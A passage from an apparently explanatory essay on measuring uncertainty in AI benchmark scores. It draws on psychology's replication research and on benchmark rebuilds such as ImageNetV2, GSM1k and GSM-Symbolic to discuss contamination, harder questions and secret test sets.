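The difference can decide whether one model counts as better than another. Suppose a second model scores 83% on the same 200 questions, again over five runs with the same run-to-run variation. Its lead of 3 points on those questions has a standard error of about 0.9, so it is clearly ahead on them. To predict which model would lead on new questions, the evaluator also needs to know how much the gap between the models varies from question to question. If the variance of the gap is 0.06, the standard error of the lead rises to about 1.9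 points and the 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to 7, so the first model might come out ahead on another 200 questions of the same kind.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalised accuracy.

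The summary also compares ways of calculating the intervals. The simplest is to divide the standard deviation of the marks by the square root of the number of questions. With one run per question in the example above, this gives 2.8 points, which is a valid standard error for generalised accuracy, though extra runs would reduce it a little. For benchmark accuracy it is about twice as large as it should be, because it includes variation between questions, which is irrelevant to a fixed test. An evaluator commits the fixed-effect fallacy by reporting only the spread between repeated runs and then describing the model's ability in science.

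### A model of the questions

NIST's preferred tool is the generalised linear mixed model, or GLMM. It adapts the approach that Baayen and colleagues used for response times to answers that are simply right or wrong. In a basic version, if p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, then:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of success on a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 2. The evaluator treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve and estimates the width of the curve from the data. She then estimates the model's generalised accuracy by averaging its chance of success over the whole curve, including difficulties that no question on the test had.

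On GPQA-Diamond, GLMMs gave similar estimates to the simpler methods, with narrower intervals, but the extra precision depends on extra assumptions. For example, if a benchmark consists of one group of easy questions and another of nearly impossible ones, a single bell curve describes it badly and the narrow interval may be wrong. NIST claims the advantage only for models that fit the data well, and notes that GLMMs provide some ways to check the fit.

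The difficulty estimates show that chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question-writers' difficulty labels, such as "hard undergraduate" or "expert", were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be difficult for people and models, or that the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. Either way, an evaluator cannot rely on the labels to put together a second set of questions that is as hard for the models as the first.

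GLMMs can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In BIG-Bench Hard, "Penguins in a Table" contains word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" tests whether models can recognise valid arguments. A set of models averaged about 83% on both tasks, but on the penguin task their success varied more between questions and less between repeated runs of the same question. The penguin score would therefore gain more precision from extra questions, and the fallacy score from extra runs. NIST used the same approach to compare languages in Global-MMLU Lite.

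### Questions that come in families

These calculations all treat the questions as independent draws, but benchmark questions often come in related groups. Ten questions may be about the same passage, or may use one template with different numbers. A model that understands the passage will tend to get most of the ten right, so the tenth question adds less information than the first.

Suppose now that the evaluator can afford only one run per question. The model again gets 80% of 200 questions right, and treating them as separate draws gives a standard error of √(0.16 / 200), or 2.8 points. But the questions belong to 20 families of 10. The intraclass correlation measures how similar the marks within a family are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than marks from different families, and 1 when every question in a family gets the same mark. If it is 0.3, the variance of the average grows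 by a factor called the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 3.7, from 2.8 to 5.4 points. The 200 questions provide about as much information as 54 unrelated ones, and the 95% interval widens from roughly 74–86% to 69–91%. An evaluator who ignored the families could easily mistake a chance lead of several points for a real difference.

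The correction is appropriate for claims about how the model would do on new passages or templates. But a teacher who will only ever use the same 20 templates with different numbers does not need to allow for templates outside the test, and can justify a much narrower interval.

### When more tasks do not help

Cronbach and three colleagues set out a general way to make such choices explicit, called generalisability theory, in a 1972 book. Researchers first name what they want to measure and the range of conditions over which the result should hold, called the universe. They then estimate variance components, the amounts of variation in the scores that come from each facet and from combinations of facets, and use them to predict how reliable a different design would be before using it. The researchers choose the facets. *AI Cartography* (2026), for example, divides benchmark scores by architecture,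 benchmark, contributor and deployment.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory in October 2026 to leaderboards for AI agents. The main dataset contains nearly 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks, by 54 models and 13 scaffolds. (A model set to think for longer counts as a separate model.) Their measure of how reliably one benchmark ranks the models is:

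Reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. MT is the variance that arises because some models do relatively better on some tasks, and MS is the corresponding variance for scaffolds. R is the remaining variance, and t and s are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. Reliability runs from 0 to 1. Difficulty that a task poses equally to every model doesn't affect it, since this lowers all the scores without changing their order.

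Adding tasks can waste money. Suppose M is 1, MT is 4, MS is 1 and R is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is 0.62. An infinite number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because MS/s does not depend on the number of tasks and stays at 0.5. Keeping the 50 tasks but testing four scaffolds would raise it to 0.74.

The real leaderboards show a similar pattern. Hardy and colleagues found that reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 when they ranked complete systems (particular pairs of model and scaffold), but between 0.148 and 0.841 when they ranked the underlying models. A company choosing a system to install could therefore trust these benchmarks' rankings of systems, at least for tasks of the same kind. A reader who wants to know which model is best often could not trust the model rankings, because some of a model's advantage may come from its scaffold.

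Adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing that already has 300 tasks, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. The order of the models on that benchmark varied so much between scaffolds that switching scaffolds could change which model came first. However, each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so this variation is hard to measure. Hardy and colleagues' index of agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The conclusion that more tasks would have helped little is therefore safer than any exact figure for how much the scaffolds matter.

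Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks makes rankings of models on varied agent work more reliable. Each benchmark favours certain models, and these advantages partly cancel out. Hardy and colleagues project that moving from one benchmark to all nine, without adding any tasks, would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. They also estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, whereas the full set costs more than $47,000. To check their model rankings, they compared them with those on four benchmarks they had left out. The average rank correlation was 0.79, against 0.46 for a plain average of scores. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models.

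A good benchmark can have a low reliability figure if the models it compares are similar. A test that easily separates strong models from weak ones may be unable to rank ten that are nearly equal. Even when the ranking is reliable, the scores themselves may be imprecise. Hardy and colleagues found the absolute scores substantially less reliable than the rankings on every benchmark, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model has passed a threshold.

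The same limit appears when an AI model marks the answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine judge models score answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5. With a single judge, adding questions cannot remove that judge's bias toward particular systems. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, reliability with one judge could never exceed 0.60 if the universe included all nine judges, one of which was deliberately weak. If the universe included only the six current judges, reliability could approach 0.80. The right figure depends on which judges an evaluator would accept as substitutes, which cannot be determined from the scores alone.

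Anand also found that the limit almost disappeared when judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving marks. But under this method a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators need to try both orders.

### Which larger set?

Each of these methods requires someone to say what the larger set is. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) proposes that evaluators do this by adopting a practice from clinical trials. Under clinical trial guidelines, researchers should define an estimand, the exact quantity they are trying to estimate. To define one for an AI test, the evaluator states the population of cases and how she obtains and handles the data, scores each case and combines the scores.

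Data handling is part of the definition because it can change what a test measures. Binette had earlier helped evaluate a system that groups patents by inventor. To save time, annotators could begin with the system's groupings and correct them, so they tended to miss its less obvious mistakes. The evaluation therefore measured how far the system's groupings fell short of their corrected versions. Binette and Reiter now say the team should have stated this as the target instead of mentioning possible bias as a caveat.

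Their example for language models is a benchmark of 494 questions that tests whether models follow formatting instructions. On easy questions, Llama 2 7b succeeded 88% of the time and Mistral 7b 80%. On hard questions, Llama succeeded 36% of the time and Mistral 45%. These are small models from 2023, but the arithmetic applies to any pair. If 60% of the questions are easy, Llama scores about one point higher overall. If 40% are easy, Mistral scores about two points higher. Nobody has said which formatting tasks the benchmark should represent, so neither mix is correct.

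Even a random sample from a well-defined population can mislead if rare cases matter a great deal. In another of Binette and Reiter's examples, two models learn to predict house values from a random selection of 2,000 census areas in California. A standard check, which tests each model on one area after training it on the others, picks the worse model about 75% of the time. That model makes absurd predictions, some in the negative millions of dollars, for a few unusual areas that are usually missing from the sample. Marking answers only right or wrong limits how much one case can change an average. But a narrow interval around average accuracy should not do much to reassure an evaluator who cares about rare, serious failures.

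Most benchmark makers gather questions from exams, websites and willing experts and then discard some, so the questions are not a random sample of a larger set. Binette and Reiter quote the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote that it is hard to know how results will generalise from a benchmark built "catch-as-catch-can". He thinks benchmarks are rarely representative or random selections of a defined kind of problem, unless a computer program generates them. The three-digit multiplication test is one of the exceptions.

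GPQA-Diamond is a more typical case. It includes only questions that experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. The "similar questions" behind a model's generalised accuracy are therefore the other questions that the same writers might have written and that would have been selected in the same way. Nobody can draw a sample from this hypothetical set, and few users care about it for its own sake.

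The same problem affects the interval of 75% to 85% in the first worked example. It accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn from a set of similar ones. If the model was trained on the benchmark's questions, or the benchmark leaves out a whole branch of the subject, the true figure for the questions a reader cares about could be far outside the interval. Some models' scores have dropped more on newly written questions than sampling error would explain. The interval is still worth reporting, because it gives a more realistic minimum for the uncertainty than the 0.6 points from repeated runs, but it can't replace a description of where the questions came from.

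## What changes results in psychology: people, designs and analyses

A formula can show how much wider an interval becomes when a facet counts as a sample, but finding out which facets make results vary requires data. Over the past decade or so, psychologists have collected such data by repeating many published studies, sometimes changing only the participants, the design or the analysis. Their results offer some guidance on which changes AI evaluators should worry about most.

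### Half of the papers held up

The broadest recent evidence comes from SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to study the credibility of social science. As part of SCORE, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The papers came from 54 journals in fields from psychology to economics and sociology.

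With each paper counted once, 49.3% replicated, meaning the new data showed a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The effects were also smaller, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so the typical share fell from about 6% to 1%.

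The success rate of replications ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the 13 definitions of success that Tyner and colleagues tried. The highest rate comes from pooling the new data with the original data, which counts the original positive result as evidence that it replicated.

Much of the decline probably comes from selective publication rather than a failure to generalise. In a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of the reported outcomes were significant, which suggests that journals seldom publish non-significant results. Significant results from small studies tend to be exaggerated, so published effects will be too large on average even if every researcher is honest.

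Suppose a true correlation is 0.10 everywhere, and many teams each test 206 people, the median sample size of the original studies. At that size, a correlation must reach about 0.14 to be significant. About 30% of the teams would find a significant correlation, and theirs would average 0.18. If journals published only those results and a large replication then found 0.10, the effect would seem to have fallen by more than 40%, even though the people, materials and setting had not changed.

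The repeats were rarely too small to detect an effect of the size that the original paper reported. The median repeat had 99.6% statistical power, meaning a 99.6% chance of detecting such an effect if it existed. The true effect may have been smaller, and the repeats had less power to detect that.

Nobody yet knows exactly how much of the decline comes from selective publication and low power in the original studies. Tyner and colleagues did not investigate the causes, and every repeat differed from its original in some way. They give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again or switch to the current president. With either choice, a different result could mean that the original was a fluke or that the effect depended on what Obama meant to Americans in 2009. The 49.3% figure reflects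 both kinds of failure, so it does not measure how often findings generalise.

### One procedure in 125 places

If replications failed mainly because groups of people differ, an effect that failed to replicate in one place should often replicate in another. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Many Labs 2* by repeating 28 published findings with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. They ran each study in about half of the samples.

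Fifteen of the 28 effects were significant in the original direction. The median effect fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications, in units of Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The size of an effect depended more on which effect it was than on where the researchers tested it. For 11 effects, the results differed between samples by more than chance would explain, but most of these differences were small. Whether participants worked in a laboratory or online also made little difference.

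An effect that is zero everywhere cannot vary from place to place, so the failed studies make the findings look more uniform than they are. Only one of the 11 effects that varied was near zero overall. Real effects fairly often varied somewhat between samples.

In *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory*, Gervais (2021) accepts that Klein and colleagues' replication project weakens a popular excuse for failed replications, that a study worked in Toledo but failed in Topeka because of some unnoticed difference between the two. He objects to what they said about culture. They scored countries on each letter of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich, democratic), split them into two groups at the average score, and found that 3 of the 28 effects differed significantly between the groups. The score classed students at a university in the United Arab Emirates as not rich, although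 the university has gold-leaf pillars.

Robin Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the WEIRD paper, take the objection further in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*. They point out that 39% of the participants were in the United States and that the researchers recruited everyone through universities or an online marketplace. On an index of cultural distance derived from the World Values Survey, the average participant's country was 0.062 from the United States, slightly closer than Germany at 0.069.

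They also simulated the project to see what cultural differences it could have detected. They assumed an effect of 0.35 standard deviations in the United States that faded with cultural distance and vanished in the most distant countries. With 60 samples and the same mix of countries as Many Labs 2, the WEIRDness comparison detected this extreme pattern only 28% of the time. When the effect halved in the most distant countries instead of vanishing, the comparison detected the difference 4% of the time. A project with so little power could easily find only 3 differences among 28 effects even if culture mattered a good deal.

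Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then reanalysed the real data, replacing the two groups with the distance index. The estimated cultural differences grew slightly, but the conclusions of Many Labs 2 did not substantially change. This reanalysis doesn't settle the matter for either side, because a better index cannot make up for people who were never recruited. The critics also argue that the variation between sites was large enough to suggest a strong cultural influence, but their simulations treat culture as the only thing that varied.

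Many Labs 2 is good evidence that a procedure gives similar results across different groups of students, but weak evidence about people with no connection to a university.

### Changing the design or the analysis

Many Labs 2 held the procedure constant and varied the people. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, compared the variation that comes from changing the people with the variation that comes from changing a study's design or data analysis. They call all three kinds heterogeneity, which is variation in true results between studies beyond what chance sampling produces.

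Their measure combines two quantities. The standard error of a single study, σ, shows how much its result would vary by chance with new participants. The standard deviation of the true effects across studies, τ, would remain even if every study had infinitely many participants. The heterogeneity factor is:

H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

H is the factor by which a researcher should multiply a study's standard error to draw a conclusion about the average population, design or analysis instead of the one she used. It is 1 when there is no heterogeneity. When it is 2, the confidence interval for that broader conclusion should be twice as wide as the published one.

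Holzmeister and colleagues used only projects that varied one thing at a time and reported all their results, so selective publication could not distort the estimates.

| What varied | What stayed the same | Estimates | Median H | Range of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Design and analysis | 70, from 13 papers | 1.08 | 1.00 to 3.91 |
| Design | Population and analysis | 11, from 2 papers | 3.36 | 1.92 to 10.44 |
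| Analysis | The data | 5, from 3 papers | 4.08 | 1.72 to 12.69 |

A project by an overlapping team shows how results vary between designs. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked 45 research teams to each design an online experiment on whether competition makes people behave less morally. Some teams measured donations to charity, some measured generosity to other participants, and about half measured cheating or deception. Huber and colleagues then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 designs, about 400 to each, and analysed all the results in the same way.

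On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations. Seven designs showed a harmful effect at the usual 5% threshold, but two showed a beneficial one. A researcher who chose one of those two would have published the opposite conclusion. The teams had rated the quality of each other's designs beforehand, and the ratings did not predict the results.

The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, 57% larger than the typical standard error of one design, so H is about √(1 + 1.57²), or 1.9. The usual 95% interval for a single design extends about 0.2 either side of its estimate, but it should extend about 0.4, several times the average effect, if the conclusion is about competition and morality in general.

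This was the lowest of the 11 design estimates. The other ten come from a single project that tested five hypotheses twice, so the median of 3.36 is based on very little evidence.

H also depends on the size of the studies. If τ and σ are both 0.10, H is 1.4. With four times as many participants, σ falls to 0.05 and H rises to 2.2, although the true effects vary no more than before. Study size could therefore explain some of the contrast between populations and designs. Where the studies used the same units, τ can be compared directly, and its median was still nearly four times as large across designs (0.23) as across populations (0.06).

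The figures for analysis are the least secure. They come from projects in which many analysts tested the same hypothesis on the same data, and a few odd analyses can change them greatly. Removing two outliers reduced the highest estimate from 12.69 to 2.72. The data were also observational, which gives analysts more choices than a simple experiment does.

SCORE's much larger reanalysis project suggests that analysts' choices change the numbers more often than the conclusions. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), only 34% of the independent reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original result, but 74% reached the same conclusion and only 2% reached the opposite one. Most of the rest found no effect or were inconclusive.

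Holzmeister and colleagues use an example to show how heterogeneity affects a single significant result. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 300 are true, with 90% power and a 5% threshold. They detect 270 of the true ones, and 35 of the 700 false ones reach significance by chance. The probability that a significant result is true is 270 out of 305, or 88.5%.

Now suppose that H is 2 and that "true" means true on average across the populations, designs and analyses that researchers might reasonably have used. The published standard errors are then half as large as they should be for that claim. About 229 of the 700 false hypotheses now reach significance, because an effect that averages zero can still be real in one particular design. Only about 222 of the 300 true ones do. Even though the researchers made no mistakes in their own studies, the probability that a significant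 result generalises is 222 out of 451, or 49.2%.

### How different were the populations?

In *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025) soon replied to the low estimate for populations, arguing that any such estimate depends on which populations the researchers sampled. If the samples are all alike, results will hardly vary between them.

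*Exposing Omitted Moderators* (Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson, 2023) deliberately looked for differences in results by giving the same tasks to 6,438 people from ten online panels and a student laboratory. One task measured the default effect, the tendency to keep the option someone has already selected for you. Others measured framing, where a choice changes with how it is described, and the sunk-cost effect, where people persist with something because they have already paid for it.

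Some of these effects were large in one panel and weak in another. The researchers linked the differences to participants' reasoning ability, knowledge, attention and experience with similar tasks. They cite an estimate that one popular marketplace has only about 7,300 active participants, who report doing more than 300 experimental tasks. This repeated exposure is perhaps psychology's closest equivalent to benchmark contamination. However, familiarity raises a model's score, while it tends to shrink an experimental effect.

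The critics used this study and its follow-ups to calculate values of H between 1.7 and 9.6, far above the median of 1.08. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues largely accepted the theoretical point in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al* (2025). They had already warned that their samples were mostly students in Western countries, and that their low estimate might not hold elsewhere.

Holzmeister and colleagues disputed the numbers. The highest values came from follow-up studies with only two samples each, too few for H to mean much. The critics had also left out a fifth task, on whether recent warm weather strengthens belief in climate change, for which H was 1.0. The original researchers had excluded it because they said it was not a randomised experiment, and they had not reported a planned analysis without the people who failed attention checks. Across the ten online panels, Holzmeister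 and colleagues put H between 1.0 and 3.2 with the inattentive participants and between 1.0 and 1.6 without them.

Dropping more than a third of the participants makes each estimate noisier, which by itself lowers H. If the losses were spread evenly, this alone would have reduced H for framing across all 11 samples from 3.0 to about 2.5. It fell to 1.6, so inattention seems to explain much of the variation.

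Whether to exclude inattentive people depends on the research question. A psychologist studying how people reason about a choice may want only those who read it. A government planning to send the same message to millions of households needs to know the message's effect when many of them barely look at it, so differences in attention count as real differences between populations.

Even the corrected figures for the randomised tasks are above 1.08, so the critics were right that the choice of samples matters. But their participants were all English speakers in three rich countries. Neither side's data include anyone like the Hadza or the Tsimane. Populations matter less than designs among the people psychologists usually recruit, but these studies cannot show whether the same is true of people in general. In *Inconvenience and generalization in building a better psychology*, a reply to a defence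 of convenience samples, Kroupin, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2025) similarly argue that without broad generalisation psychologists will capture only a narrow sliver of human cognitive variation.

### Four predictions for AI tests

If AI testing resembles psychology in these respects, four things should also be true. Each of these predictions could turn out to be false, but they are not blind forecasts, because evaluators already had some relevant results.

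1. Scores fall on newly drawn material. Effects that researchers had selected for publication shrank in new data, and developers similarly choose training data, prompts and model versions partly because they do well on known benchmarks. A model should therefore do worse on new questions that someone writes by the same recipe. It would count against this if scores on several benchmarks held steady, with enough new questions to reveal a drop of a few points. A drop is good evidence for the prediction only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones. Evaluators can check by also testing a model whose training ended before the original benchmark appeared. If that model's score falls just as far, the new questions are probably harder.

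2. Changing a test's design moves results more than changing the population. The design of an AI test includes the prompt, the answer format, the scaffold and the scoring rule. The population is the people whose requests the questions represent, including the languages they write in. It would count against this prediction if scores differed more between groups of users or languages than between versions of the test that competent evaluators would accept. Evaluators should choose those versions before seeing any scores, since anyone can produce a huge difference with a deliberately bad prompt. The prediction is least secure for languages and users far from those that developers had in mind, because the evidence from psychology comes mostly from similar populations.

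3. Repeating one procedure elsewhere gives similar results. Many Labs 2 found this for students in different places, and it should hold for different teams that test the same model version with the same questions, scaffold and scoring rule. It would count against the prediction if their scores differed by more than repeated runs by a single team do. The teams need to agree beforehand on what counts as the same procedure. Otherwise someone could explain away any disagreement by finding a small difference in the settings afterwards, much as psychologists once blamed Topeka.

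4. Written claims outrun samples, and the wording improves before the sampling does. Klein and colleagues labelled their comparison of cultures as exploratory but put it in their abstract, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that 50 of 403 later articles cited the project on cultural differences or WEIRD samples. Adding a sentence about limits is also much cheaper than recruiting people in another country, and the WEIRD paper did not transform where psychologists find their participants. In AI, papers should begin to admit the narrowness of their tests before the tests become much broader. It would count against this if a random selection of papers kept their titles and abstracts within what they had tested, or if benchmarks came to cover more languages, users and kinds of task while the claims stayed as loose as before. The second outcome is a real possibility, because new test questions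 are so cheap.

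## New questions, reworded questions and changed test conditions

The smallest changes to a benchmark are to collect more questions in the same way, reword the old ones, or keep the questions and change the test conditions. Plenty of results from all three kinds of change can be compared with the first three predictions. The earliest large experiment used photographs and predates today's language models.

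### ImageNet, rebuilt

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that, for most of the 2010s, was the main test of how well computers could recognise images. For each photograph, a system had to choose among 1,000 labels. Researchers had compared their systems on the same test photographs for years, and many people suspected that the systems had become good at those photographs in particular. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website, uploaded at around the same time, and asked workers on the same online marketplace to check the labels.

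Every system scored roughly 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs. The best system on the old test fell from 83% to 72%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44%. But the ranking hardly changed. The former leader came third, AlexNet stayed 64th, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

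Chance could explain a difference of only about one point in a test this large. The later systems lost slightly less than the earlier ones. If years of tuning to the old photographs had caused the drop, the later systems should have lost the most, since their designers had more past results to learn from. Recht and colleagues therefore suspected that the photographs were the cause, although this comparison would not detect tuning that hurt every system equally.

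At least ten workers had judged each photograph. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original level on a new test set that matched the old one in how often workers accepted the label. When Recht and colleagues instead picked the photographs that workers accepted most often, accuracy was 2.1 points above the original level. Both new sets came from the same pool and had correct labels. The choice of photographs therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, which is roughly the range across nearly all the neural networks published after AlexNet.

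The careful matching was still biased because it relied on a noisy estimate, from only ten workers, of how easily people recognise a photograph. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the workers' agreement again and corrected for this bias, which explained all but 3.6 (±1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop. Most of this drop, the best-known in a benchmark score, therefore came from photographs that were harder than intended.

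### School maths, rewritten

Language models added a risk of contamination, because most benchmarks are freely available online and can end up in training data. This probably affected GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

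The researchers took unusual care to make the new problems as difficult as those in GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from AI, and a second person had to reach the same answer independently. Test-takers solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Other people were shown four old problems and one new one, and picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Two language models too old to have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, although models that weak presumably solved few problems in either.

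Scores were up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly all versions of Phi and Mistral, two families of mostly small models, did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about the same on both sets. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop did not mean that a model could only recite memorised answers.

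Changing the details of old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original 100 problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, fell from 87% to 79.1%, but GPT-4o only fell from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the names alone made little difference to scores, while changing the numbers had a larger effect. The paper suggests that language models cannot genuinely reason and instead imitate steps from their training data.

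Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all small and open, using a mixed-effects statistical model that treats the templates as a sample. Only eight of the 20 showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, despite the claim in *GSM-Symbolic* that the range had not grown much. After adjusting for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. For five of the eight, the drop was not significant under any of four other prompt formats.

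This weakens the sweeping conclusion about reasoning more than it weakens the evidence for a drop. With only 100 original problems, a real loss of several points could easily fail to reach significance. But the agreement among 21 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them were tested on the same 100 originals. If those happened to have easy numbers, every model's score would appear to drop.

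Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to the problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were a bit small. Many models subtracted the five kiwis. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96% on the original problems and 77.4% on the altered ones. But the altered problems contain a trap that the originals lack, so the drop is evidence of a weakness in the models of 2024, not of inflated scores on the originals.

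### Three causes of a drop

Contamination, tuning and harder questions all lower scores on a new test, but an evaluator can often tell them apart by checking which models' scores fall the most.

| Cause | Pattern to look for | Does a private test prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contained the old questions | Bigger drops for models that can reproduce the old questions, and none for models that predate them | Yes, as long as the questions stay secret |
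| Developers kept whichever versions did best on the public test | Bigger drops for models whose developers had more past scores to learn from | Mostly, if developers get few results back |
| The new questions are harder or different | Drops for people too, and for models that never saw either set | No |

GSM1k fits the pattern for contamination fairly well. Zhang and colleagues found that models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have bigger drops, though the link was loose (the squared rank correlation was 0.36). Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop. Its makers probably didn't keep the benchmark out of the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues think that a sufficiently capable model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. If so, a contaminated benchmark may still give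 roughly the right score for a strong model, though only a new test can confirm it.

Benchmark makers can also make a test harder by selecting harder questions. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an 899-question test of expert knowledge that included a question only if at least three of five leading models got it wrong. The top score was 53%. The same models would probably do better on unfiltered questions about the same subjects, because these questions were chosen partly because models fail them.

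### Do current models still drop?

Recent studies of old benchmarks still find inflated scores. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that scores fell significantly when the researchers paraphrased the questions. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and classed 13.8% of them as contaminated. He estimated that contamination added 3 to 5.4 points to scores, depending on the subject area. The rate was 66.7% in philosophy, but that is probably six questions out of about nine. The six models he tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer current.

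A paraphrase can be harder than the original question, so a drop in scores after rewording may not be due to contamination. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each drop with the drop for models known to be uncontaminated. It still finds that contamination raises scores.

Current models fare better in comparisons between published and secret questions. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 160 public tasks and 80 secret ones. Eight models did better on the public tasks and ten on the secret ones, with an average difference of less than a tenth of a point. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several mental skills, found a correlation of about 0.97 between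 public and private results across 47 models and settings, and no model did suspiciously well on the public part.

These results are weak evidence against the first prediction. When a benchmark is new, its public questions have had little time to enter training data, so similar scores on the public and secret questions mainly confirm that the two sets are equally hard. A gap that opened over the next year or two would be much more informative. For now, the evidence suggests that score drops were common among smaller models in 2024, that scores on old public benchmarks are probably still a few points too high, and that the leading models' scores don't generally collapse on new questions.

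### Keeping the test secret

Developers cannot train on questions they do not have, so NIST's new programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, tests models on unpublished data (NIST, 2026). Organisations supply a dataset and a task, developers submit their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme launched in July 2026 with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and results from a single model.

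Keeping a test secret guards against contamination, and it limits tuning if developers cannot submit hundreds of versions and keep the best. But a secret test may be just as narrow as a public one. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting performance on its tasks to resemble performance on new data and tasks, but suggest that some generalisation might become possible once there are many more tasks.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find, and mistakes are common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who checked six physics benchmarks found wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions or marking errors in all of them. These flaws made leading models look substantially worse than they were. In every benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol answered more than 90% of the corrected questions correctly within four attempts. Evaluators who keep their questions private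 therefore need another way to have them checked, such as an audit by experts who agree to keep them secret.

Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if open models mastered it. They admitted that this secrecy was imperfect, because testing a company's model meant sending the problems to the company's servers.

### Same questions, different conditions

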